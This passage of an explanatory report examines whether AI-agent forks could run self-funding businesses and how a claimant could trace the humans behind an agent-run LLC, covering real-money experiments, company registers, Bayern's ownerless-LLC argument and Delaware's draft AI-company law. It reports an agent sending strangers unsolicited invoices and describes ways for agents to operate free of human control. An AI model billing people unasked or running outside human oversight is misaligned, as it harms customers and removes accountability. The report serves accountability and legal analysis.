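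Experiments with real money require models to find customers, which the freelance tests leave out. The newest is *Make Me a Million-Bench*, by Andon Labs, a research company that sets up AI-run businesses. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 per business. Andon Labs provided bank accounts, card payments and web hosting, but prohibited human help and unsolicited sales messages.

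After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money, $2,742 in total. Fable's businesses made 11 of the 12 sales. One of them, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and had the largest loss, $503. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because its businesses lost the least, an average of $89, although they sold nothing. The result gives no sign that an agent can quickly start earning more than it spends, though three days is a very short time for a new business, and plenty of human founders would have lost money too.

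Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar experiment from the summer, in which seven models each got $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing from customers. Together they spent about $360 from their bank accounts, while inference cost about $2,800, so checking only the bank statements would have missed almost nine-tenths of the cost.

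The customer's lawyer should therefore check that the bookkeeping LLC itself pays the $300 inference bill. If the bill doesn't appear in the LLC's statements, someone else may be paying it or running the model on their own computer. Either way, that person is helping to keep the service going.

Invoices can also mislead an investigator. In the same experiment, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices. The business had billed over forty times its starting money but had no revenue.

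Most of these agents had to start a business from scratch, whereas a fork that outlived its operator would more likely inherit one that already had customers. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* comes closer, because its agent took over an existing iPhone app with 61 users. After 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the experiment had lost $447. One day of trying to grow an app is a poor test of whether an agent could keep a profitable service running for years, and none of the other experiments tests that either.

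### Andon Market

Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, has run for much longer. It opened in April 2026, managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models. The founders gave Luna $100,000 and a shop with a three-year lease. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Good Morning America reported early on that the rent was around $7,500 a month and that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and taken $2,000 in revenue.

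Five months after the opening, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. Revenue was far below even the cost of the AI, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes reports from SFGate and *IEEE Spectrum*. At the average rate of $8,000 a month, the remaining money would last another seven or eight months. An agent can evidently lose money for over a year if its sponsor pays enough in advance.

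People also did much of the work. They handled the goods and approved Luna's decisions, and one clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store". In August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written.

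Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, managed by an agent that uses Google's Gemini. The café took $5,700 in sales in about its first month, but the agent had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget by then, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Some of that money went on setup and some on mistakes, such as 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff.

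Each of these businesses has a person or company that an injured customer could pursue. Andon Labs formally employs the San Francisco shop's two workers and guarantees their pay (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Even a much smaller project, Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, needed a human to open its bank-side accounts before an agent took over with $100. The project had earned nothing by the end of its second day.

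### Whether the results apply to forks

Almost all of this evidence comes from closed models, whose weights nobody outside the developer can copy. In July 2026 the Remote Labor Index leaderboard listed no open-weight models. The businesses also ran on closed models, with the possible exception of Qwen 3.8. Alibaba releases some Qwen models openly and keeps others on its own servers.

The best-known fork with money of its own is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey fine-tuned from one of Meta's Llama models. It became a cryptocurrency millionaire in 2024, mostly because people gave it bitcoin and "meme coins", tokens whose price depends largely on jokes and publicity. We can infer little from these gifts about whether a fork could live on fees from customers. Ayrey is also publicly known as its creator. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this kind are fragile because they depend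 on one source of income, typically issuing meme coins.

Forks may cost less to run than agents that use Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). At that price, the bookkeeping service's entire $300 inference budget would buy 37.5 million input tokens and no output. That is less than the average of 39 million input tokens that Bottleneck Labs' agents each used in three days.

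The Chinese company MiniMax, by comparison, reports that its open-weight M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour. On $300 a month, the service could run it for ten hours a day. Running it continuously would cost about $720 a month, more than the service's entire current costs. A cheaper model might also make more mistakes, which would raise the cost of failed attempts and refunds. Nobody has published a test that measures both the savings from a cheaper model and the added cost of its mistakes for a fork serving real customers.

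### How close self-funding agents are

Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents "a near-term possibility". They argue that the necessary parts already exist because agents can do paid work, hold cryptocurrency, pay for computing and update their own methods. One of their few examples of income is an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts. That amount is revenue, so the agent may or may not have made a profit.

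Qu and colleagues concede a gap in the evidence, but describe it differently in two versions of their paper. In the March 2026 version, they wrote that benchmarks suggested agents could already cover their costs on a range of tasks, though a "substantial gap" remained between isolated tasks and continuous business. In the April version, they wrote that agents struggled to generate value consistently, and that there was "limited evidence" agents could support themselves over long periods. They cited the 2.5 per cent score on the Remote Labor Index and called for benchmarks that measure revenue and cost together.

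Part of that gap has since narrowed, because the best score on the index is now more than sixteen times higher. Andon Labs has also run the kind of test they asked for, measuring profit in real markets, and every business lost money. The parts may well exist, as Qu and colleagues argue, but no agent in these experiments has combined them into a business that pays for itself. Because scores are rising this fast, an investigator should check the fork's accounts rather than rule out self-funding based on last year's results.

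Another objection is that few people would want to build an agent that keeps its own earnings. Qu and colleagues answer that an agent less dependent on any one platform might survive account bans and so earn its developer more. They add that some people may release one as an experiment, with no interest in the profit. The first answer assumes that the developer still gets paid, so an investigator would have a person to find.

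### Where the profit goes

A fork can fund itself and still have an owner who takes the profit. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent and its copies:

- **Independent wallets:** each copy keeps everything it earns, and the developer gets nothing.
- **A shared wallet:** the copies and the developer use the same funds, so the developer can benefit from the earnings and can also hold the agents back by withdrawing money.
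- **"Taxation":** each copy keeps enough to operate and sends part of any surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer.

Qu and colleagues expect the last two to appear first, because they give developers a reason to build the agents. Under both, a person still benefits after the agent no longer needs support. An investigator who finds no money coming in from a sponsor should therefore look for money going out to an owner.

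The lawyer can check the bookkeeping LLC's $3,000 balance against its earnings. At $250 a month, the service would take 12 months to save that much. If it has run for two years at that rate, it has earned $6,000, so about $3,000 has gone elsewhere. If it has run for only six months, it has earned $1,500, and somebody probably put in the other $1,500. The lawyer should ask for bank statements from the day the account opened, because the monthly figures may have changed and a single balance doesn't show who paid money in or took it out.

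If a service ran without anyone's support, its financial records would show that customers' fees were its only income and covered every bill, and that nobody withdrew the surplus. The records might look the same whether the operator had died or the owner was saving the profits. The bank would still have the name of whoever passed its identity check. If the statements show regular transfers to another company, the lawyer will also need to find out who owns that company.

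## Finding the people behind a company run by a fork

An LLC can hold a bank account and sign contracts in its own name, so the bookkeeping service's invoices and bank statements may never mention a human. Somebody still had to create the LLC and get it a tax number and a bank account. Each step leaves a name with a different office. The names may belong to one person, or to several people who have never met, only some of whom will know who really controls the business.

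### The names on a US company's papers

| Role | What it involves | Must it be a human? | Who has the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Signing the document that creates the LLC | No | The state, on a public filing |
| Member | Owning the LLC | No | The LLC, in its private operating agreement; some states also publish it |
| Registered agent | Accepting lawsuits and official letters | No | The state, on a public filing |
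| Responsible party | Controlling the LLC, for the purposes of its tax number | Yes | The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), in confidence |
| Person the bank verifies | Controlling the LLC or owning a large share of it | Yes | The bank |

An investigator usually starts with the articles of organisation, the short document that creates an LLC, because anyone can get a copy. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021) requires the articles to give the LLC's name, its agent's name and street address, and the agent's signed acceptance. The organisers can add other details, but they don't have to name the company's owners. Ohio doesn't make LLCs file annual reports either, so the state may have nothing newer than the original document.

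The organiser is often an employee of a law firm or formation company who signs hundreds of formation documents and has no other connection to the business. But the employer has a client file and a record of who paid. US courts generally don't treat a client's identity as privileged, so they can usually make a law firm disclose it.

The registered agent may be a company that serves thousands of LLCs. Delaware requires every LLC to give its agent the name, address and telephone number of a human contact. The contact may be an employee rather than an owner, but they should know who gives the instructions.

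The tax form comes closer to naming the person in charge. A company applies for its employer identification number (EIN) on Form SS-4, where it must name a "responsible party". The IRS defines this as the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, and since 2019 has required it to be a human unless the applicant is a government body. It tells applicants not to name a nominee, meaning someone who lends their name for the application, and requires companies to report any change of responsible party within 60 days. The IRS can't normally give the name to a private claimant, but the LLC should have a copy of the form, and a court can order it to produce that copy.

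Under a federal rule that took effect in 2018, banks must identify each human who owns 25 per cent or more of a company, and also one human with significant responsibility for running it. If five people own 20 per cent each, the bank doesn't have to identify any of them as an owner, but it must still identify someone who runs the company. The bank's file should therefore always lead to at least one human, which makes it the most useful of the five records when companies own other companies.

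Criminals can falsify some of these records. Pape (2026), in *How a fraud ring weaponized New Jersey business filings*, reports that eight people pleaded guilty in an $11 million scheme that altered or invented entries in a business register, then used them to open accounts at about 30 financial institutions. An investigator should therefore get a company's whole filing history, not just its current entry. If the agent and the address both changed shortly before the bank account was opened, the people named in the older filings may be victims of the fraud.

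### Ownership registers in the US, the UK and the EU

The US briefly had a rule that would have put the bookkeeping LLC's owner on a federal list. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control them) to the Treasury's financial crime office, FinCEN. Reporting began in January 2024, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the US. Companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state still have to report, but they don't have to include owners who are US persons.

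An American LLC with an American owner therefore falls outside the rule for two separate reasons. The customer's lawyer has lost less than a regulator has, because the list of owners was never public. FinCEN could share it with law enforcement agencies and, with the company's consent, with banks, but not with a customer suing over bad bookkeeping.

In the UK, the lawyer could look up the owner for free. British companies must tell the public register, Companies House, about anyone who holds more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes, can appoint most of the board, or otherwise has significant control. At least one director must be human. For years Companies House published whatever companies sent it, and people registered invented names. Since November 2025, new directors and controlling owners have had to prove their identity, and existing ones had a year to do the same.

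EU countries also keep registers of beneficial owners, but the public can't freely search all of them. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a rule that had opened them to everyone, because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. Newer EU law gives access to people with a "legitimate interest", such as journalists investigating money laundering. A customer with an ordinary negligence claim may not qualify, and would then have to ask a court for the information.

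### Manfred and Aineko LLC

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a US company. According to JBizNews, ClawBank said nobody had directly instructed the agent to do so and cited a registration for Aineko LLC in Ohio. If a company could really be formed this way, it would lack the people listed in the table above.

*Manfred Has an EIN*, a post by the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, gives a detailed version of the claims. Manfred reportedly filled in Form SS-4 on the IRS website, received an EIN within seconds, opened an insured bank account in the LLC's name and set up a crypto wallet. The post adds that no human signed the founding documents. Justice Conder, who developed ClawBank, more cautiously called it the first such case "to the company's knowledge" in a statement quoted in Gadget Review's *AI Agent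 Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*.

Outsiders can check only Aineko LLC's company filings, which Ohio publishes. These show who signed its articles and who agreed to be its agent, but they can't show whether software typed the answers or whether a human had suggested the idea. Evidence for that would have to come from Manfred's logs and Conder's instructions. The tax number and the bank account are confidential, so the public has to rely on ClawBank's word for those.

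The law does show where humans or existing companies must have been involved. Ohio requires "one or more persons" to sign the articles, which can include a company but not a program. Conder built ClawBank through another company, Fraction Software LLC of Kent, Ohio, and either Conder or Fraction could have signed. If Manfred typed the signature, a court would probably attribute it to whoever was using Manfred. Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) quotes the standard American summary of agency law, which calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Somebody with an Ohio address must also have agreed to be the statutory agent.

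The tax form needed a human with a taxpayer number. The IRS website issues an EIN immediately after checking the responsible party's details, so we would expect a wait of a few seconds if Manfred had entered a real person's details. According to BlockEden.xyz, either the form named Conder or another human, in which case Manfred does not officially control the company, or it contained statements that the IRS would regard as inaccurate. The bank also had to identify a human.

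Conder is the obvious candidate for most of these roles, but this is an inference that the filing could disprove. ClawBank said only that ownership and tax rules still applied "where required", without naming the owner. BlockEden.xyz also suggests that the company might have trouble with federal ownership reporting, but FinCEN's March 2025 rule had already exempted Ohio LLCs.

Manfred may well have done all the paperwork, but the forms still have to contain a name. People have always been able to have someone else fill in their forms, so Manfred's involvement matters less to an investigator than it might seem.

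### A service that verifies the owner

Four weeks later Meow, a US financial technology company, began letting customers form companies through AI agents. Arvanaghi's *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (2026) announced that an agent could create an LLC, open its bank account, issue a card and send an invoice in a single conversation. In April, The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* had described the company's banking service as needing no human "to initiate any action".

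A fork needs a human to own its bank account. Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026), written by an investor in Meow, states that the legal account holder is still a person or a verified company, and that the agent could not finish the application until its user had signed off on the verification documents.

In the process described in *Founder Identity Verification* (Crawford, 2026), the agent sends the founder a link to Plaid, an identity-checking company. The founder photographs a government identity document, takes a selfie for comparison, and gives a taxpayer number and home address. A foreign founder may be able to use just a passport and an address. Plaid then tells the agent only whether the founder passed. An investigator who obtained every message the agent wrote might therefore not find the founder's name, and would have to ask Plaid or the bank. The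 bank must keep the identity data for five years after the account closes.

Meow doesn't repeat the check when the same person forms another company. This also helps anyone tracing the companies, since one verified profile may link a dozen LLCs that look unrelated on the public register.

Meow's *Onboard a business entity via the API*, a guide for programmers, requires every company to name a primary representative and to verify its representatives' identities. The representative can follow a personal link, or whoever is making the application can submit the representative's name, date of birth and identity number. Only the first method is good evidence that the named person took part, so a lawyer who receives a name from the bank should ask which method was used.

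Arvanaghi recommends giving each new agent its own LLC, partly to keep the "blast radius" small. This is a legitimate reason to form a company, and businesses have long separated their risky ventures. It can also limit what someone with a claim can collect. If one founder had ten agents in ten LLCs, each holding $3,000, the companies would have $30,000 in total, but a customer of one LLC could normally collect only from that LLC's $3,000. Finding the common owner wouldn't by itself let the customer collect from the other nine.

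### Bayern's company without members

Manfred's LLC almost certainly has an owner, but Bayern argues that an LLC could lawfully go on without one. He first made this argument in 2014 and defended it at length in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019). An LLC is already a legal person, and he claims that software could make all its decisions, not that the law recognises software as a person.

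The argument starts from LLC owners' freedom to write their own operating agreement. The agreement can make the company's actions depend on anything a court could verify, including a program's output. Businesses already do this on a small scale, for example when a formula sets an owner's pay and nobody checks the details. If a founder's agreement leaves every decision to a program, and the founder then withdraws but the LLC survives, nobody inside it has the power to overrule the program.

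Most of the legal dispute is about whether the LLC survives. More than twenty states base their LLC statutes on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law under which an LLC dissolves once it has had no members for 90 consecutive days. The model law lists the rules that an operating agreement can't change, and the 90-day rule is not among them. The official commentary also describes the dissolution rules as defaults, which apply only if the agreement doesn't say otherwise. The exceptions are the rules that let a court or the state dissolve a company. Bayern concludes that an agreement could lengthen the 90 days or remove the limit.

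Bayern's reading of the model law is good, but his New York example is weaker. He points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that New York lets an LLC exist without members for 180 days "or such other period" as its agreement provides. The statute gives that time so that the last member's legal representative can agree to continue the company and bring in a new member. It also lets the operating agreement provide otherwise, which helps Bayern's argument. Still, the provision as a whole reads like a rule about replacing an owner who has died, and a judge would have to be willing to interpret it as letting a company permanently have no owner.

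Bayern needs only one state's courts to accept a memberless LLC, because the others would probably recognise it. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal organisation.

For states that require an LLC to have members, Bayern also suggests that two LLCs could each be the other's only member. Each would then have an owner on paper, but no human would own either. Circular ownership has long been a concern in company law because directors could use it to keep themselves in power. In Delaware, for instance, a corporation can't vote shares it holds in another corporation that controls it. Bayern notes that the typical LLC statute has no such ban.

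A third version has many human members but gives none of them any power. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen mostly at random, whose agreement allows no change unless 990 of them consent, so eleven members could block any change. An investigator would get 1,000 names from the company's records and might find that none of those people had ever made a decision.

In each version, the company no longer has any humans in it, but humans helped set it up. Someone wrote the operating agreement, someone was named on the first tax form, and the bank had to verify a person before it opened the account. *How do I handle beneficial ownership for joint ventures*, from a bank's partner called Meow, requires an applicant whose company is owned by two others to identify the individuals who ultimately own or control those parent companies. If two LLCs owned each other, there would be no such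 individual to identify, which ought to prompt questions.

### The replies to Bayern

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written often about AI, argued between 2017 and 2019 that the scheme would fail. This account of his argument comes entirely from Bayern's reply, which is hardly a neutral summary, but the main points are clear.

Scherer's first argument is that a company with no members has stopped being an LLC, because New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern answers that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section expressly deals with LLCs that temporarily have no members. If the definition allows a memberless company to exist for 180 days, it can't be what forbids one from existing for longer.

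In Virginia, people can even form an LLC before it has any members, and the statute sets no default time limit for finding one.

The Virginia example only partly supports Bayern's argument. Lawyers use that rule for "shelf" companies, which they create in advance and leave idle until a client wants one. Bayern admits that these differ from a business run by software, but they do show that a company doesn't cease to exist as soon as it lacks a member, which is the narrower point that Scherer denied.

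Scherer's broader objection is that courts would refuse to read the statutes in a way that leads to an absurd result. Bayern replies with a hypothetical in which an LLC run by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out and go to court. Bayern asks what they have lost and what a judge should do. He argues that returning the house to the seller, who has already been paid, would be unfair to the company's creditors and anyone else who had dealt with the company. He adds that lawyers once thought single-owner companies were peculiar but now accept them.

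The neighbours are easy to answer because they have no real complaint, but a customer who has lost $40,000 does. That customer may not need to win the argument about members. If the memberless LLC is valid, the customer can sue it. If it dissolved after 90 days, it still exists while somebody settles its affairs, and the model law allows the customer to sue it during that time. The dispute matters to the customer mainly if a court might hold that the LLC's protection had failed and that the founder was personally responsible.

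Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, objects on different grounds. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he accepts that software can control an LLC under existing law, but considers this dangerous. He expects such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to punish is the greatest advantage. He doubts that any one government could stop them, since they could move somewhere more lenient. Bayern quotes his warning that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the argument's premises, but leaves the dangers for another occasion. Bayern's answer to Scherer concerns whether the scheme is lawful. It doesn't address LoPucki's objection that the scheme is dangerous, and wasn't meant to.

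LoPucki also observes that American states don't know who controls the companies they charter. This is the most practical objection, and FinCEN's 2025 exemption has made it stronger. Bayern similarly notes that operating agreements are private, so a third party would have to discover that a company had no members and then prove it.

### What legislatures have done since

Bayern wrote in 2019 that the hard questions would go unanswered until such companies existed and somebody had a specific complaint about one. The best-known decisions on organisations run partly by code don't settle those questions. In 2023, for example, a federal court entered a default judgment against Ooki DAO, a group that ran a crypto trading system. Ooki had not registered as an LLC, so the court had no reason to consider what happens to an LLC without members.

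Several state legislatures have ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a person in 2024. These laws would stop a program from counting as a member of an LLC. It is less clear whether they apply to Bayern's scheme, in which the LLC is the legal person and the program only determines what the LLC does.

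Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, goes further. It would also bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's manager, director or officer. This is a more direct answer to Bayern, although a court might still have to decide whether a program merely referred to in an operating agreement is "managing" the company. Delaware's legislators are considering the opposite, a type of company called an AIC that an AI agent would manage, but even an AIC would need one human, according to *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* (Cawley, 2026).

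### Companies for blockchain organisations

A few places have passed company laws for organisations that run partly on software. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group whose members typically vote with digital tokens through smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. Wyoming created a form of LLC for DAOs in 2021. The law allows "algorithmic" management, which sounds like what Bayern had in mind, but it also requires a DAO to have at least one member.

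The Wyoming bill had critics within the crypto world. metalex and Abualy, in *Wyoming’s Legal DAO-saster*, argued while it was still pending that it added burdens without solving any problem, since DAOs were already using ordinary Delaware LLCs. They listed several of its requirements:

- The company must state the address of any smart contract it uses in its public filing.
- It must have a registered agent in Wyoming.
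- It must dissolve if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year.

They called the first of these a nightmare for security and privacy. It would be very useful to an investigator, though, because anyone with the address can see which wallets voted and where the money went. The investigator could then trace some of the wallets' owners through an exchange.

metalex and Abualy also thought that "algorithmic management" was close to meaningless. A smart contract does nothing until somebody sends it a message, so they saw humans as managing every DAO. That was a fair description in 2021. An AI agent with a wallet can now send those messages, and a record of votes on a blockchain doesn't show whether a person or a program cast them.

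Wyoming added another legal form in 2024, for nonprofit associations with at least 100 members. A bookkeeping business run by one operator could not use it. Tennessee passed a law in 2022 for "decentralized organizations", which are also LLCs and can be managed by either their members or smart contracts. The Marshall Islands, a Pacific republic that has long registered foreign-owned ships and companies, passed a DAO law the same year. Under that law, a DAO must identify people with large voting stakes but not every small token holder.

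All these companies have members, so a fork that used one would not be ownerless in Bayern's sense. A claimant is more likely to face a long list of members with tiny stakes and no real names. People in a group that skips registration altogether take a greater risk, because a court may treat them as partners.

### The owner of the bookkeeping LLC

The customer's lawyer can start by downloading the LLC's articles and every later filing, which should name the organiser and the registered agent. Neither is likely to be the owner, but the agent can accept the lawsuit, and once there is a lawsuit the lawyer can demand the agent's client file.

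Next, the lawyer can compare the people the bank verified with the names in the suppliers' records and the bank statements. If the person the bank verified also pays the web host and receives the transfers out of the account, that person is almost certainly in charge. If the money goes to someone else, the verified person may be a nominee. They then have a strong reason to explain the arrangement, because otherwise they look like the owner.

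The LLC must produce its operating agreement, its list of members and its copy of Form SS-4 if the court orders it to. Its tax records are also worth requesting, because people who are vague about who owns a business are often more precise when they divide up its taxes. Unless it has chosen otherwise, an LLC with a single human owner doesn't file its own federal income tax return, and the owner reports the profit on their personal return. A profit of $250 a month would add $3,000 a year to that return. An LLC with two or more members normally files a partnership return, with a form for each member showing their share.

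The member may be another company. If it is British, the lawyer can look up its controlling owners at once. If it is from another US state, the search starts again with new articles, a new agent and perhaps a new bank. Each extra layer costs money, so it is usually cheaper to first ask the LLC's own bank, which should have found a human behind the layers before opening the account.

The LLC could also have lost its only member, most likely because the owner died rather than because someone was testing company law. Suppose the owner died on 1 March and nobody took over, but customers kept paying and the software kept working. Under the model law's default rule, the LLC would dissolve at the end of May, and the customers and the bank might not notice. The lawyer should then look for a probate file, the court record of a dead person's estate. It would name the person handling the estate, who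 may be able to take control of the LLC or settle its affairs.

If the owner deliberately withdrew instead, the operating agreement should show when, and who was to make decisions afterwards. The lawyer should compare that date with the date of the $40,000 error, because an owner who left after the error was still in charge when it happened.

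## Company laws proposed for businesses run by AI

An ordinary LLC can already leave its decisions to software, and the only record of the human behind it may be in a bank's files. Legislators and academics have proposed new kinds of company for businesses run by AI agents. Some would make it easier to find and sue a responsible person, but at least one might not require such a person.

Delaware has the most detailed proposal. The state is the legal home of nearly 2.3 million businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026).

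### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a company managed by an AI agent and owned by a single member. At first, AICs could exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a trial in which the state supervises businesses and may exempt them from some of its rules. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice would decide which businesses to admit. Each test could last up to two years, and the sandbox would close after 30 months.

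The member of an AIC chooses the AI agent, which runs the business and acts for the company. If the AIC loses its agent, the member must run the business itself and choose a new agent within 30 days. The draft does not rule out a fork as the agent. The AIC's operating agreement must summarise the agent's "structure, abilities, and training", so an investigator who obtained a copy might learn which model the fork came from without statistical tests.

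### The names on an AIC's papers

The member must sign a public certificate of formation under penalty of perjury. The certificate gives the member's name, the registered agent's name and address, and the purpose of the business. A sale of the company takes effect only when the new member's name is on file. An Ohio LLC, by contrast, can leave its owners off the public record.

Cawley correctly reports that an AIC would need one human, but that human doesn't have to own it. Although the draft defines a member as either an individual or one of several types of Delaware company, only an "entity" can apply to the sandbox, and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals. Because the applicant becomes the member, every AIC would belong to another company during the trial. An AIC can't own another AIC, but an ordinary LLC could, and the draft doesn't require that LLC to have a human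 owner.

The human is the "member representative", an individual who acts for the member. The AIC's registered agent must keep this person's postal address, email address and telephone number, and must forward any lawsuit to them as well as to the AIC. The registered agent must also follow any identity-checking rules the Secretary of State makes. It must have a staffed office in Delaware and represent more than 50 companies that aren't AICs, which would stop someone from setting up a registered agent just to serve their own AIC. If a claimant can't deliver a lawsuit to the registered agent, they can deliver it to the Secretary of State.

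Before selling anything to a customer, an AIC would have to provide the member's name and contact details, the end date of the test and a notice that the member has a liability shield. In the bookkeeping case, this would save the customer's lawyer most of the search for a defendant. A customer who goes ahead would agree to bring any dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which could be expensive for someone in another state with a $40,000 claim.

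The draft also limits testing to customers that are entities. Read literally, this limit would allow an AIC to keep the books of a small company but not those of a self-employed plumber.

### Records, knowledge and intent

The AI agent must document every action it takes in a record signed at least electronically, and the member must document its own actions too. The member must keep all business records about the test for at least two years after leaving the sandbox. The draft's definition of a record includes everything the agent "receives as input or creates as output". For the bookkeeping error, that should include the invoices the agent read, the entries it made and any instructions it received.

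Some legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended, which is hard to establish for software. The draft therefore presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can work out from its design and training. It also presumes that the agent intends its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily careful person would foresee.

These presumptions could help a customer who claims that an AIC lied. They matter less for a careless bookkeeping error, because a negligence claim doesn't require intent. They also don't apply to the member, so proving that the agent knew something doesn't prove that its owner knew it.

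Records that members submit to the sandbox's officials would be exempt from Delaware's public-records law. The officials could share them with other agencies, foreign regulators and grand juries, but private claimants are not among the listed recipients. A customer who sued could still ask the court to order the AIC to produce its logs. A journalist or competitor without a lawsuit would have only the public certificate and whatever the committee chose to publish.

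### The liability shield and the capital requirement

The member doesn't have to pay the AIC's debts merely because it is the member. Claimants suing the owners of ordinary companies sometimes argue that the company was only the owner's instrument. Under the draft, that argument can't succeed on its own if the AIC had enough capital when it caused the harm.

The member is still liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", or if it let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose. "Willful" is defined unusually broadly here, to include conduct that the person should have known was of a kind the law prohibits. The member also remains liable for its own conduct, so the customer could sue it for choosing a fork that it knew made arithmetic mistakes. But none of these exceptions covers an honest mistake by the agent.

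For honest mistakes, creditors would have to rely on the capital requirement. An AIC is "adequately capitalized" only if it meets all five of these conditions:

- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has enough capital for the business it does.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its total assets exceed its liabilities plus a minimum capital amount.
- Its cash, or investments it can quickly turn into cash, at least equals that minimum.

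The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. The member must put in enough cash at the start to meet the conditions and add more whenever the AIC would otherwise fall short. The member can't take money out if that would leave the AIC with too little.

### A $40,000 debt in a company with $25,000

Suppose the bookkeeping service were an AIC with $25,000 in cash and no other assets, and that its minimum capital was also $25,000. It then makes the error that costs a customer $40,000. If A is the company's assets, L its liabilities and M the minimum, the fourth condition is

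A > L + M.

The AIC now needs more than $40,000 + $25,000 = $65,000. It has $25,000, so the member must contribute more than $40,000. The AIC can then pay the customer in full and still have its minimum capital. (Strictly, the company needed slightly more than $25,000 even before the error, because its assets must exceed the total. A member who put in exactly the minimum would lose some of its protection.)

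Whenever an AIC holds only its minimum, the member must contribute at least as much as the new liability. The draft makes the member liable to the AIC for this money and lets a creditor enforce the duty on the AIC's behalf. On this reading, the member guarantees all the company's debts, and the liability shield gives the member very little protection. The owner of the bookkeeping LLC, by comparison, would normally lose only the $3,000 in the company.

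The member could reasonably reply that the shield covers liability "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise", which seems to describe exactly what the creditor is asking for. Courts also try not to read one part of a statute in a way that makes another part pointless. The creditor could answer that the shield only prevents claims for the AIC's debts, whereas the contribution is a separate debt that the member owes to the AIC. Both readings fit some of the text, and a legislator could settle the point in a sentence.

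The member might also avoid the duty by closing the AIC, which it can do at any time. The draft then limits the member's total liability for claims to what the AIC has paid the member since dissolution. If that limit covers the unpaid contribution, the customer would get at most the AIC's $25,000, minus any unpaid annual tax ($1,000 a year), which is paid first in an insolvency. The customer could argue that the member already owed the $40,000 before the dissolution, so the AIC must collect the debt as one of its assets. It would be safer for a claimant to demand the contribution as soon as the loss appears.

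Another clause makes the AIC reimburse its member for many legal liabilities. It has exceptions for disloyalty, carelessness and improper payouts, but not for failing to contribute capital. Read literally, the clause might let a member reclaim $40,000 that a creditor had forced it to pay into the company. A court would probably refuse, but the clause is another sign that the draft needs more work.

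Even a member with a clear duty to pay may have no money. An LLC that owned an AIC would have its own liability shield, so its owners would not normally have to supply the $40,000. Applicants must prove that they have adequate capital of their own, but the draft does not require any further capital test after admission.

### If the member dies or goes bankrupt

An AIC's member loses that status on entering bankruptcy. An individual also loses it on death or if a court appoints a guardian for them, and a company loses it when it dissolves. An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, whereas the model LLC law allows 90 days. The operating agreement can't change this rule, so Bayern's company without members could not exist as an AIC.

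After dissolution the AIC exists only to settle its affairs, though it may keep trading for a reasonable time if that raises the value of its assets. The last member's legal representative may settle its affairs but doesn't have to. If nobody does, someone would have to notice the problem and ask the Court of Chancery to appoint a receiver, who would take charge of the company's property. Meanwhile the agent could keep taking orders from customers who don't know the company has dissolved.

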